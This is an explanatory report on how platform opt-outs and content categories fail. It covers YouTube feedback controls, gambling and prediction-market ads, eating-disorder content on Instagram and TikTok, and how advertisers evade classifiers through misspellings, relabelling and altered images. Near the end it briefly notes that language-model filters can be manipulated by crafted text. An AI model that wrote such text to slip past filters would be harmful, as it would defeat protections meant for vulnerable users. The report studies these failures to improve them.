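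- "Don't recommend channel": 43%
- "Remove from watch history": 29%
- "Dislike": 12%
- "Not interested": 11%

Mozilla's *Quantitative study* counted a recommendation as unwanted if it was too similar to a video the person had already rejected. Research assistants, 24 in all, compared 44,434 pairs of rejected videos and later recommendations, and judged 22% of the pairs too similar. This is far above the normal rate because Mozilla had deliberately included many likely matches. A machine-learning model trained on the assistants' judgments estimated the rate for the control group at about 2.3%.

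In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) found that "Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted videos from the homepage, compared with 11% of unwanted recommendations in Mozilla's study. They ran 139 automated accounts in August 2022, two months after Mozilla stopped collecting data. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, three political and one critical of religion, and then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic.

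People and programs use the button differently, which probably explains much of the gap. The automated accounts pressed it whenever they found a video on the topic, up to 40 times in a row, and watched nothing else in between. Mozilla's volunteers who used the button rejected about five videos each and went on using YouTube as usual. Some may have watched more videos like the ones they had rejected.

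The 88% figure applies only to the homepage. Liu and colleagues found that no button made a significant difference on the page where a video plays, and Mozilla's figures cover both places. So "Not interested" can work well on the homepage for someone who keeps using it, but most people will get much less from it.

Many people don't know these controls exist. In a survey of US adults that accompanied the experiment, 44% had never heard of the "Not interested" button and about 65% had never heard of "Don't recommend channel". Making feedback easier should help. Among Mozilla's volunteers who gave feedback no more than 50 times, those with the one-click button gave it about twice as often as those without.

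YouTube objected to Mozilla's standard. Gizmodo quotes its spokesperson, Elena Hernandez, as saying that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a fair point about "Not interested", since YouTube never promised that the button would remove a topic. Mozilla also acknowledges that one click perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole subject. But the reply confirms that people who wanted to exclude a topic from their recommendations had no button designed to do it. The worry about echo chambers also makes much more sense for political views than for gambling.

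The objection doesn't apply to "Don't recommend channel", which gives YouTube a specific instruction. This button also comes closest to separating the two failures, because YouTube always knows which channel a video belongs to and so can't miss a label. In Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group came from the same channel as a rejected video, compared with about 0.1% among people who had asked YouTube not to recommend the channel.

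YouTube seems to have followed the instruction about three times out of four. Some people may have searched for the channel and watched it again, but Mozilla thinks this is unlikely to explain every failure.

Liu and colleagues found that YouTube almost always honored "Don't recommend channel". After their accounts had used it, blocked channels supplied at most 2% of the homepage. A good deal of the topic remained because other channels covering it, which the accounts had not blocked, supplied between 16% and 24%.

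None of these experiments tested Google's opt-out for gambling ads, which comes with a stronger promise than any of the controls above, so they don't show how often it fails.

### Audits that check whether a control exists

More recent audits cover many more controls, but they say less about how much unwanted content gets through.

Researchers at New York University and Northeastern University tested 86 child safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds* says that 51 of them were broken, buried or missing. In an article for the Social Science Research Council, the researchers explain that they checked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. A setting that works but is hard to find therefore counts as a failure, as does one that does nothing, so the 51 can't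 be used to measure how much harmful content still reaches children who turn these features on.

Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025) comes closer to testing an opt-out. The child-advocacy group found that pressing "not interested" on Instagram test accounts didn't significantly change the type of content the accounts received. The report's summary gives no figure for the change, so readers can't compare it with the results from TikTok or YouTube.

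One of Fairplay's examples does help to separate the two failures. A tester misspelled "starve myself" in Instagram's search box. Meta's AI assistant recognised that the search was about eating disorders, but the results on the same screen still suggested accounts with eating disorder content. At least one part of the app had identified the subject, so the failure looks more like an ignored label than a missed one. (This was a test of Instagram's general protections, which apply without an opt-out.)

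Official audits could go further, because auditors can ask platforms for internal data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to pay for independent audits, and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reviews several of them. The accounting firm EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings had an influence. For Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that users could find and change the settings. *Beyond the Checkbox* criticises these audits for overlooking how users experience the controls. Platforms A and B would both pass these audits, and so would a platform that removed only one of the 40 gambling items.

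Privacy opt-outs are easier to audit, because auditors don't have to judge what any content is about. Global Privacy Control is a browser setting that sends every website a person visits a signal that they don't want to be tracked. *Google, Meta, Microsoft systems fail to honor opt-out signals, audit says* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that an independent audit found more than 124,000 advertising cookies on popular websites despite this signal. Missed labels can't explain these cookies, and better classifiers wouldn't help a system that receives a clear request and doesn't act on it.

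### What happens when an opt-out works

Opting out of a sender's messages avoids the labelling problem. If a bettor unsubscribes from a bookmaker's messages, the bookmaker only has to take the bettor's name off its list.

Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026), in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, tested the effects of opting out of gambling marketing with 227 regular bettors in Australia. They asked a randomly chosen group to opt out of emails, texts, app notifications and calls from every bookmaker they had an account with, and to send proof. Over the next two weeks, the people who did so placed 23% fewer bets than the control group, spent 39% less and reported 67% fewer short-term harms, such as feeling distressed about their betting.

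These large effects suggest that residual exposure to gambling marketing does real damage, but they probably overstate what opting out does. The researchers dropped 151 people who had been asked to opt out but sent no proof, and kept only 96 who did. People in the control group only had to say they were willing. Anyone who unsubscribes from every bookmaker and takes screenshots may already be more determined to bet less, so the two groups were no longer split purely at random. The participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own betting.

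The 151 people had all agreed in principle to opt out, and the researchers offered everyone in the study up to 50 Australian dollars for completing the surveys. Even so, about 60% of those asked to opt out either didn't finish or didn't prove that they had. Unsubscribing from one bookmaker at a time is hard work, and it doesn't stop ads from bookmakers the person has never used. A single switch for all gambling ads would be much easier, but it would again require labels.

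## Harmful content that no category covers

A single switch for gambling ads can remove only the ads that the platform counts as gambling. An ad the user meant to exclude may fall outside that definition and get through even if every label is correct.

We can tell such a gap in the taxonomy from a classifier's mistake by giving a careful reviewer the item and the written definition. If the reviewer would apply the label, the classifier made a mistake. Otherwise, the taxonomy has a gap, which a better classifier would not fix.

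Suppose a person's feed contains 40 items that they would call gambling, and the platform's definition covers 30 of them. The classifier finds 27.

Share labelled = coverage × recall = 30/40 × 27/30 = 67.5%

The platform checks its classifier against its own definition, so it will report a recall of 90%. Even a perfect classifier would raise the share labelled only to 75%, and the other ten items would still get through. Nobody checking the labels would notice those ten, because they are correctly unlabelled under the platform's definition.

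### How gaps arise

Harmful ads can escape a category because it is too narrow, even when no advertiser disguises anything. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, cite a 2020 report that YouTube repeatedly showed fertility ads to infertile women who had tried to opt out. A category built around prams and nappies would leave out ads for fertility clinics, though those ads may hurt more.

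A product can also be newer than the taxonomy. Its writers describe the products they know, so a newer product goes into the nearest existing category or into none.

The law can also create a gap, because platforms have to obey advertising law and tend to adopt its categories. If a regulator licenses a product as a financial contract, a platform may apply its finance rules, even if customers use the product to bet on football.

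The hardest gaps to fix involve content that harms only some viewers. A film with flashing lights is harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with photosensitive epilepsy. A reviewer can't tell whether the film will be harmful without knowing who will watch it.

### A bet or a swap

Prediction markets are new and legally disputed. Kalshi, one of the best known, runs an app where people buy contracts on future events, such as who will win a football game. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the home team wins. Someone who buys 100 of them pays $60 and collects $100 if the team wins. A sportsbook that returns $100 on a winning $60 bet offers the same gain and loss.

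The two businesses work differently behind the screen. A sportsbook sets the odds and takes the other side of each bet. On a prediction market, the buyer usually trades with another customer who expects the opposite result, and the price moves with demand. (Kalshi sometimes takes part in the trades itself, according to the law professor Steve Vladeck's newsletter, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026).)

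Kalshi says it is a federally licensed exchange and its sports contracts are "swaps", a type of financial contract regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). If that is right, states can't apply their gambling laws to them. The CFTC supports this view. Many states reply that the contracts are sports betting under another name, as Proskauer's *Hedge or Bet* explains. Nevada's governor, Joe Lombardo, said they "constitute gambling", according to The Nevada Independent's *Federal appeals court allows Nevada to ban Kalshi and other prediction markets*.

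An event contract could also be gambling. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* reproduces a passage of the federal Commodity Exchange Act that allows the CFTC to bar event contracts involving "gaming", terrorism, assassination or war. Congress may have distrusted such contracts, or it may have expected exchanges to sell them unless the CFTC objected, and the passage is consistent with both.

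Three federal appeals courts have ruled on Kalshi's sports contracts, and they disagree. The Third Circuit sided with the company in April 2026 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*). In August, the Ninth Circuit allowed Nevada to apply its gambling laws in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026). That case was at a preliminary stage, and the court held only that Kalshi was unlikely to prove that the contracts are swaps.

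A Sixth Circuit panel was firmer in September, holding unanimously that the contracts are not swaps and that federal commodities law would not protect them from state gambling law, according to Tupikova (2026), *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*.

Kalshi treated the Ninth Circuit's ruling as only a partial defeat. Its spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said the judges had agreed with the Third Circuit that states can't regulate trading on a federally licensed exchange. In her reading, the two courts disagree mostly about whether a contract on a football game is a swap.

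### Where the litigation stands

On 2 September, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to take the case it lost in the Third Circuit (NPR, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026). Ohio, 38 other states, the District of Columbia and the National Football League urged the Court to agree (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026). Kalshi has asked all the judges of the Sixth Circuit to reconsider its loss there (Law360, *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling*).

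Three petitions were pending at the Supreme Court by 9 November, according to Vladeck. In late October the CFTC had sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two co-founders with felonies.

The CFTC approved a final rule on event contracts on 4 December, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). Yang's *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction Markets Case* reports that rules finalised that day explicitly put sports contracts under federal jurisdiction. The following Monday, Kalshi cited the new rules when it asked the Supreme Court to delay its review. Until the Court rules, the same contract may be a legal financial product in one state and illegal gambling in another.

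A ruling for either side would still be a poor guide to what a former bettor wants to avoid. Since 19 October, a separate CFTC rule has excluded licensed sportsbooks and casinos from its definition of swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Swap Carve-Out for Licensed Sportsbooks Takes Effect*). Under the CFTC's approach, then, a $60 bet on the home team is a swap on Kalshi but not at a licensed sportsbook. That may be a sensible way to divide work between regulators, but the person placing the bet would hardly notice the difference.

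### Does Google's gambling opt-out cover these ads?

Google began accepting ads for prediction markets on 21 January 2026, under a separate policy. According to *Google bans prediction market ads in Connecticut, fifth US state excluded* (Rijo, 2026), an advertiser can qualify if it is either a CFTC-authorised exchange that mainly lists event contracts or a registered brokerage that gives its customers access to such contracts.

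Google excluded Nevada from the start, Ohio in June, and Michigan, New York and Connecticut by 7 October. In September, Connecticut's consumer protection regulator had ordered nine companies to stop offering sports contracts there. Tennessee won the same Sixth Circuit ruling as Ohio but wasn't among the five states, so court rulings alone don't explain Google's list.

A former bettor in New York should therefore see no ads for prediction markets on Google, with or without an opt-out. Google allows the ads in New Jersey, so if they move there, whether they see them may depend on the gambling switch.

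The separate policy doesn't establish whether that switch covers prediction market ads. The policy governs who can buy the ads and where they can run, while an opt-out depends on the label each ad gets. The switch's name includes social casino games but not prediction markets, so the question is open, and a user can't answer it from the menu.

Researchers could answer it with test accounts in a state where Google allows the ads. They would turn the switch on for half the accounts, give every account the same history of interest in betting, and count the prediction market ads each group saw.

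If the switch doesn't cover these ads, Google could extend it fairly easily. It has to certify every advertiser that runs them, so it already knows who most of the sellers are and wouldn't need a classifier to identify them.

Brokerages would be harder, because some sell event contracts alongside shares and cryptocurrency. Rijo points out that Google's Connecticut ban also covers "related products" but doesn't define them, so it is unclear whether the ban would apply to a trading app's ad that never mentions event contracts. Anyone designing an opt-out would have to answer the same question, since removing every brokerage ad would hide many ordinary ads for pensions and shares.

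### People who had already barred themselves

Some people go further than opting out of ads and join a self-exclusion register, a list of people whom gambling companies have agreed, or are required, to turn away. The companies check customers against the list, so nobody has to label ads.

But a register still depends on a category, because only certain kinds of companies have to check it. If that duty comes with a gambling licence, an app licensed as a financial exchange doesn't have to check the register. Some people who had barred themselves from sportsbooks went on to lose money on prediction market apps. Their cases show that this gap can cause harm, but not how often it does.

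Kalshi began its own opt-out in March 2025. That helps people who recognise that they need it, but someone who had already signed a register might reasonably have thought they had nothing more to do. They would have had to opt out again at each prediction market, much like the Australian bettors who had to unsubscribe from one bookmaker at a time.

In April 2026 Kalshi joined a shared register, so that one opt-out request could reach several companies. A register is much easier to check than a classifier, because each company either uses it or doesn't. It has no effect at companies that don't join, and Connecticut alone sent orders to nine companies. It also doesn't stop the ads by itself, because a video site has no record of who is on the register unless someone shares the names.

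### Instagram posts that harm some viewers

Writing a category for posts that trouble only some viewers is much harder than adding a company to a register or a product to a list.

Meta's researchers examined posts of this kind on Instagram in an internal study that Reuters made public in October 2025. Of the 1,149 teenagers in the study, 223 said Instagram often made them feel bad about their bodies. "Eating disorder adjacent content" made up 10.5% of what those 223 saw, compared with 3.3% of what the others saw.

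Adjacent content breaks no rule and fits no restricted category, but it resembles content that does, or may cause similar harm. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens*, eating disorder adjacent posts on Instagram featured "prominent display" of chests, buttocks or thighs, "explicit judgement" about body types, and material related to disordered eating or negative body image.

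At these rates, a teenager in the first group would see 21 such posts in a feed of 200, and one of the others would see about seven. The 223 teenagers in the first group were 19% of the total and, if everyone saw the same number of posts, received 43% of this content.

Meta's existing tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content in the study, which means they would catch 15 posts out of every 1,000. This sounds like a terrible classifier, but Meta had built the tools to find posts that break its rules. They could have been excellent at that and still missed nearly all of these. In the terms of the earlier formula, coverage was close to zero, so recall hardly mattered. (Sensitive content is also a broader group than eating-disorder-adjacent content, so the figure isn't the miss rate for those posts alone.)

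The study found a correlation, which has at least three possible explanations. The posts may make teenagers feel worse about their bodies. Teenagers who already feel bad may look longer at such posts, and Instagram may respond by showing more. A third factor, such as an interest in dance or bodybuilding, may lead to both. Meta could separate these explanations by showing fewer of the posts to a randomly chosen half of a group of teenagers and later asking the whole group how they felt.

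Whether these posts cause the problem or only make a bad evening worse matters a great deal if Meta wants to hide them from every teenager. It matters less for an opt-out, because a girl who says the posts upset her has a good reason to avoid them either way.

But she may not find a category that fits. Meta already bars weight loss ads for users under 18, but what she sees are posts, not ads. The UK's list for adults covers posts that encourage eating disorders, and a photograph of someone in a swimsuit doesn't do that.

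Meta could add a category for posts that prominently show bodies, but this would also hide swimming lessons, dance videos and holiday photos from a user's friends. A narrower category for posts that judge bodies would hide fewer of these, but it would miss photographs posted without commentary.

Some of the harm may also come from repetition. She might not mind one such post in 200 but be bothered by 21. A label describes a single post, so it can't show that the last ten were similar. Meta could limit how many of these posts she sees in a day instead of hiding them all, but it would first need a tool that recognises them.

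### What viewers put on their own lists

People who want to avoid upsetting material have written much more detailed lists of it than the platforms have. On the website Does the Dog Die?, visitors vote on whether a film contains a dead animal, a car crash, needles or someone vomiting. On Archive of Our Own, a large library of fan fiction, authors use tags to tell readers what a story contains.

Kovacs and colleagues combined these warnings with records of what people liked, so researchers could test how often recommenders suggest sensitive material. For films, they matched the votes to ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation service. They counted a warning as present if at least 75% of the votes were "yes", absent if at least 75% were "no", and unclear otherwise.

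For fan fiction, they used earlier work by Wiegmann and colleagues, who had sorted 41 million tags into 36 kinds of warning. They then gathered the public "kudos", the archive's version of likes, for part of that collection.

| | Films | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 32,604 | 306,111 |
| Users | 162,541 | 1,304,303 |
| Ratings or likes | 22.9 million | 45.9 million |
| Kinds of warning | 137 | 36 |
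| Work-and-warning pairs marked as present | 3.5% | 5.3% |

These lists include distinctions that a short menu can't. The film warnings separate the death of a child from the death of a parent, and the fan fiction warnings separate childbirth, miscarriage and abortion. Gillian Brockell had only "parenting" to choose from after her son was stillborn. With warnings like these, a bereaved parent could avoid stories about birth and miscarriage and still see ones about raising a ten-year-old.

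The film list also includes flashing lights, shaky camerawork and hospital scenes. Few people would call a hospital scene harmful in general, but someone who has just lost a relative may want to know about it. Voters only have to say whether the scene is there, not whether it is harmful, and each viewer can decide what to avoid.

### Did recommenders amplify the warnings?

Kovacs and colleagues also tested whether simple recommenders showed people more of this material than they had chosen before. For 1,000 randomly selected users in each dataset, they compared the top 100 recommendations with the user's own history:

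Amplification = (share of recommendations with the warning ÷ share of history with the warning) − 1

If 10% of the films in someone's history and 5% of the films recommended to them are gory, amplification is −50%. Amplification was averaged over all the warnings.

The personalised recommenders, which predict what someone will like from the choices of similar people, amplified warnings the least. On average, they suggested fewer works with warnings than users' histories contained. Recommending the highest-rated films to everyone amplified warnings the most for films, as did choosing stories at random for fan fiction.

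This is some evidence against the idea that personalisation always pushes people towards sensitive material, but the recommenders were so inaccurate that we can't learn much from them about TikTok's or Instagram's. The researchers hid some of each user's likes and checked whether the recommender could find them. In fan fiction, 0.0051% of the personalised recommender's top 100 suggestions were hits, compared with 0.0049% for random choices.

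The measure also works badly for people who avoid a topic completely. If nothing in a user's history has a warning for that topic, the formula would divide by zero, so the researchers add one imaginary item with the warning. Suppose someone has rated 50 films, none of which shows a child's death. The imaginary film raises the share of such films in their history to about 2%. If two of their 100 recommendations show a child dying, amplification is about zero, even though their history contained no such films.

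An average can also hide a badly affected minority. In Meta's study, most teenagers saw little of the adjacent content, but a fifth saw a lot. No user in either dataset had opted out of anything, so the test doesn't show how well a recommender would follow an opt-out request.

### Would a longer list close the gap?

A longer list of categories helps when people can name what they want to avoid and reviewers can recognise it. Prediction markets and miscarriage both fit that description well, so platforms could add them. But someone has to supply the extra labels that more categories require.

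The film dataset has about 4.5 million pairs of a film and a warning, and about 79% of them have no votes. A filter that hides only films with a confirmed warning would let all of those through. If 5% of the pairs without votes deserve a warning, about 176,000 warnings would be missing, more than the 156,000 that voters have confirmed, and the filter's recall would be 47%. A stricter filter could hide every film without votes, but most of the catalogue would disappear.

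A classifier could fill in some of the missing labels, but it needs examples to learn from, and detailed categories have fewer. Of the 306,111 fan fiction works, 174,391 have the pornography warning and 67 have the body-shaming warning. The body-shaming warning would be the most useful one to a teenager trying to avoid posts that judge people's bodies.

More detail also makes it easier to choose the wrong switch. "Does an animal die" and "Is there a dead animal" are separate film warnings, confirmed for 2,495 and 2,822 films, so at least 327 films have only the second. A viewer who excluded only "Does an animal die", expecting it to cover both, would still be offered those films. A platform could group related warnings under one switch, but it would have to decide which ones belong together, and people who wanted the finer choice would lose it.

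Even a long list of categories leaves some content without a specific one. Seven of the 36 fan fiction categories begin with "other", such as "other-medical" and "other-pregnancy", and they account for 19% of the warnings in the dataset. A reader who wants to avoid one medical subject may have to exclude everything in "other-medical", which covers 21,428 works.

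## Content reworded or relabelled to escape a category

More detailed categories don't help when authors work to stay out of them. Suppose a platform adds prediction markets to its gambling category, and a company that sells event contracts responds by advertising a sports news site that links to those contracts. The company still sells the same product, but its ad no longer fits the category.

This is relabelling: changing an item's wording, format or declared category so that it escapes a category while its offer or effect stays the same. An author can change:

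- the declared category, by leaving a political ad undeclared;
- the wording, by misspelling a banned hashtag;
- the product named, by advertising a betting company's news site;
- the format, by presenting an ad as a personal post;
- the signal a classifier uses, such as a famous face in a picture.

A missed label affects the person who opted out in the same way whether it results from deliberate evasion or an honest mistake. But an honest mistake stays fixed once the platform corrects it, while a determined author will look for another way to avoid the label.

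The best evidence comes from rules that apply to everyone, such as bans on political ads. Authors have less reason to get around an individual opt-out, because they lose only the people who opted out.

### Political ads that nobody declared

The easiest way to keep an ad out of a category is not to declare it. Facebook relies on advertisers to declare ads about social issues, elections or politics, then runs its own checks for undeclared ones. Users can also ask Facebook to show them fewer ads on this topic, but that request may not apply to undeclared ads.

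Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, examined 33.8 million ads that ran between July 2020 and February 2021. The counts for undeclared ads appear in Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*, apart from the first row, which follows from the published percentages:

| Undeclared ads | Number |
|---|---|
| Political, and Facebook caught them | about 32,000 |
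| Political, and Facebook missed them | 116,963 |
| Not political, but Facebook labelled them political | 40,191 |

Facebook's checks had a recall of about 22% and a precision of about 45%. In the United States, the false alarms included ads for online shops and public health messages about COVID-19.

The system worked as well as it did because most advertisers were honest. The study covered 4.2 million political ads, and the undeclared ones came to less than 4% of that number. Some advertisers who didn't declare their ads probably weren't hiding anything. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) identified a few advertisers in Brazil's 2018 election who had included the disclaimer required by election law but had never declared their ads to Facebook.

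Other advertisers had a clear motive not to declare their ads as political, because Facebook temporarily banned political ads around the 2020 US election. During the ban, 1,018 advertisers that had previously run only political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ones.

Meta and Google stopped accepting political ads throughout the EU in autumn 2025, shortly before new EU rules on such ads took effect. Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues studied what happened in Hungary in *The Houdini Ads* (2025). Most political ads disappeared, but Google let some through under labels such as "Autos and Vehicles" and "Beauty and Personal Care", and sometimes gave identical ads different labels.

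Meta also labelled identical content inconsistently. The National Resistance Movement, a campaign group with ties to the Hungarian government, ran one AI-generated video as 30 ads that differed only in their target audience. Meta later labelled 21 of them political but not the other nine. Disguise can't explain the difference, because the video was the same in all 30. If each copy has a 30% chance of escaping the label, independently of the others, an advertiser who submits five has an 83% chance that at least one will escape it.

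Even a correct label can come too late. Meta removed 47 of the group's ads that autumn, but 18 had already run for at least a week. Before Hungary's April 2026 election, a Facebook page whose name means "dog adventures" ran 121 ads for five AI-generated videos. *The Enforcement Gap*, by Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, reports that Meta classified all 121 as political and took ads down one at a time. In 96% of the cases they observed, the page put the same content back up within a day of the previous ad ending.

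Meta could have stopped this by comparing each new video with those it had already removed. Google did worse with the same campaign, removing none of the 15 ads that the researchers' partners reported to it.

### New spellings for blocked words

In 2012 Instagram banned hashtags that promoted eating disorders. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues found 672 alternative spellings of 17 restricted hashtags (*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, 2017). Of the 2.4 million posts in their data, 51% used an alternative spelling and none of the originals.

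The researchers measured each spelling by its edit distance, the smallest number of letters someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn the original word into that spelling. "Color" and "colour" have an edit distance of 1. Over time, spellings three or four edits away from the original became more common. The same growth didn't happen on Twitter, which suggests that Instagram's ban caused the growth on Instagram.

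A filter can allow for one or two wrong letters, but each extra edit it allows makes it match more unrelated words. The new spellings also helped hold the community together. Newcomers used the most heavily altered spellings, and posts with them got more likes. An author who picks up a new spelling to fit in will use it whether or not it gets past a filter.

The ban may also have left the most troubling posts under the new spellings. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that these posts mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider eating disorder community. Flow's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that some users had by then stopped using hashtags or other written clues altogether, which leaves a word filter with nothing to match.

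Instagram still had trouble with much simpler changes in 2025. Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported that Meta had blocked a two-word search term for teenagers because accounts promoting eating disorders used it. When a teen test account typed the words without a space, Instagram returned anorexia-related content.

That is an edit distance of 1, and a filter that ignored spaces would have caught it. Internal documents also showed safety staff had warned that Meta was failing to maintain its automated detection of eating disorder and self-harm content. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had since fixed the search-term problem with a new automated system and human input.

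TikTok faced a similar problem with "SkinnyTok", a hashtag for extreme dieting. The Washington Times (2025) reports that TikTok blocked searches for the tag in mid-2025 after pressure from France's digital minister, Clara Chappaz. Marie Claire's *TikTok Banned SkinnyTok* reports that a misspelt version soon replaced it. One influencer presented her weight-loss community as a "mindset" and as "Not Disordered. Just Disciplined".

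A spelling filter can't catch that second change, because every word is ordinary. Michigan Public's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok. But content promoting unhealthy eating persists* (2025) gives another example from videos called "What I eat in a day". One woman ate only a croissant all day, while another ate a balanced 1,800 calories. The two videos can have the same title and hashtags, so a classifier has to estimate how much food is shown.

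Blocking every new spelling would also hide content that many people want. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) examined 612 hashtags on TikTok and found ten that people used to get around moderation, all in the eating disorder recovery community. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) used GPT-4 to summarise the descriptions of videos with such tags, and most summaries were about recovery. People who write about their own recovery may misspell a word because they expect the platform to hide the correct spelling.

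Letting through everything labelled "recovery" would be just as risky. In interviews for *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, young people who had experienced eating disorders named three unhelpful kinds of content on TikTok. One was gym and fitness posts from accounts that claimed to be about recovery.

### Betting brands with something else to advertise

A betting company can also keep its name in public view by advertising something other than betting. After Italy banned nearly all gambling advertising in 2019, operators turned to "alibi brands" such as LeoVegas.news, which looked like the gambling brand but did not directly promote gambling, and they remained highly visible in professional football.

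*Regulatory Whack-a-mole* (Torrance, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, reports and commentaries on gambling marketing restrictions in 13 jurisdictions. It covers six types of restriction, from limits on what ads may contain to near-total bans. For every type, the review found that operators had moved their marketing to places or formats that the rules covered less well.

Torrance and colleagues cite an experiment in which safer-gambling ads that carried a betting company's branding increased viewers' urges to gamble. A careful reviewer might well leave such an ad out of the gambling category because it tells people to gamble less, but a former bettor could be worse off seeing it than seeing no ad.

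Some illegal gambling operators openly seek out people who have tried to stop. In Britain, they advertise that they aren't part of Gamstop, the national self-exclusion register, according to Critical Gambling Studies' *Gambling industry black market warnings about illegal gambling* (2026). A filter that treated the register's name as a sign of a support service would let these ads through to people who had barred themselves from gambling.

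Restrictions can do some good even when companies adapt. After Spain restricted gambling promotions in 2020, gamblers opened 263,000 fewer accounts and total bets fell by €216 million, according to *Sports sponsorship, gambling bans, and regulatory compliance*. The number of active accounts and the amount deposited didn't change, and Torrance and colleagues think operators shifted their focus to keeping existing customers. That is less encouraging for opt-outs, because many people who opt out of gambling ads will already have accounts.

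The review has some weaknesses. It covers only work published in English, and most of the studies looked at one country at one time, so they can't show whether broad restrictions are harder to get around than narrow ones. (It also describes all 13 jurisdictions as high-income, although one of them is Nigeria.)

### Ads that look like ordinary posts

When a bookmaker publishes a joke about last night's match on its own account, the post doesn't go through the ad auction, so an opt-out that covers only ads will not remove it.

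Torrance and colleagues report that people of all ages are significantly worse at spotting gambling "content marketing" than conventional ads. In a study of US social media, about three-quarters of the unpaid gambling marketing broke the industry's voluntary code, while the paid ads followed every rule the researchers checked. Platforms review paid ads before running them, which may explain the difference.

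The same difference may explain how two apparently conflicting claims in Britain can both be right. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates ads there, says the "overwhelming majority" of gambling ads follow the rules. Studies of unpaid gambling posts on Twitter found that 68% to 74% broke at least one. The ASA's *Keeping gambling advertising responsible and protecting young people* describes an AI system that scans about 10,000 paid ads a month, all from licensed operators, and lists content marketing as a separate area the regulator is working on.

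A ban on ads gives advertisers a reason to switch formats. Liberties (2026) found that after Meta and Google stopped selling political ads, political campaigns in Hungary turned to undeclared ads, paid influencers and pages run by allied groups. An opt-out from political ads would cover at most the undeclared ads.

### Changing what a classifier detects

Someone who knows or guesses which details a classifier relies on can change those details and leave the rest of the content the same. The Hungarian government's street billboards showed its opponents as puppets, along with the face of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Its nearly identical ad on Meta left her face out. Hunyadi and colleagues believe this was a tactic to get past Meta's filter, and Meta did classify the ad as non-political. Another ad turned a claim about the opposition's tax plans into a cartoon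 in which a fox warns animals on a riverbank about a property tax. The river shares its name with the opposition party, so Hungarian viewers would have understood the reference at once.

Similar tricks could defeat an opt-out from AI-generated content. Deezer, a music streaming service, introduced a switch in October 2026 that lets listeners filter out AI music. In its announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, the company said it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day.

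This opt-out concerns how a song was made, which a listener often can't hear. Detectors look for traces that AI software leaves in the audio, and someone may be able to disturb those traces without changing the song's sound much. For *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), Deezer researchers Darius Afchar, Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal and Romain Hennequin trained a detector that was 99.8% accurate in their tests. At that rate it would miss about 180 of 90,000 AI tracks, but the researchers warned that it could do worse on altered audio or on music from generators it hadn't been trained on.

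Language-model filters have weaknesses of their own, including text written to manipulate the model.

### When disguise pays

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this behaviour as a game. The platform moves first and publishes its classifier. Each author then decides whether to change their item. If an author changes item x into item y, then:

Author's payoff = f(y) − c(x, y)

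Here f(y) is +1 if the classifier lets the item through and −1 if it doesn't, and c(x, y) is the cost of the change. Getting a rejected item through is therefore worth 2. The author finds the lowest-cost change that would get the item through and makes it only if it costs less than 2.

Suppose a betting ad has a gambling score of 0.8, the platform's threshold is 0.5, and lowering the score costs the advertiser 5 per unit. The cost might come from design work or from customers no longer understanding the ad. Lowering the score to 0.5 costs 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is less than the gain of 2 from escaping the category, so the advertiser benefits from disguising the ad.

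If the platform lowers its threshold to 0.3, disguise costs the advertiser 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and is no longer worthwhile. But the platform also removes honest items that score between 0.3 and 0.5, such as the children's card game.

The lower threshold doesn't stop every disguised ad, either. At these prices, an advertiser can afford to lower an ad's score by just under 0.4, so ads that started below 0.7 can still score below 0.3. To stop every ad that started at 0.5 or above, the platform would need a threshold of 0.1, which would also remove honest items that score from 0.1 to 0.5.

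Hardt and colleagues' model avoids this problem because honest authors change their items too. The maker of a card game whose ad scores 0.4 would pay 1.5 to lower the score to 0.1, and the ad would get through. In practice, a charity that runs a recovery service may not know that the platform has hidden its ad from some people, and it has little reason to pay a designer to change the ad.

The platform can do better by making disguise more expensive. If lowering an ad's score cost 20 per unit, an advertiser could not afford to lower it by 0.1 or more. The platform could then leave its threshold at 0.5, and only ads with original scores between 0.5 and 0.6 would escape.

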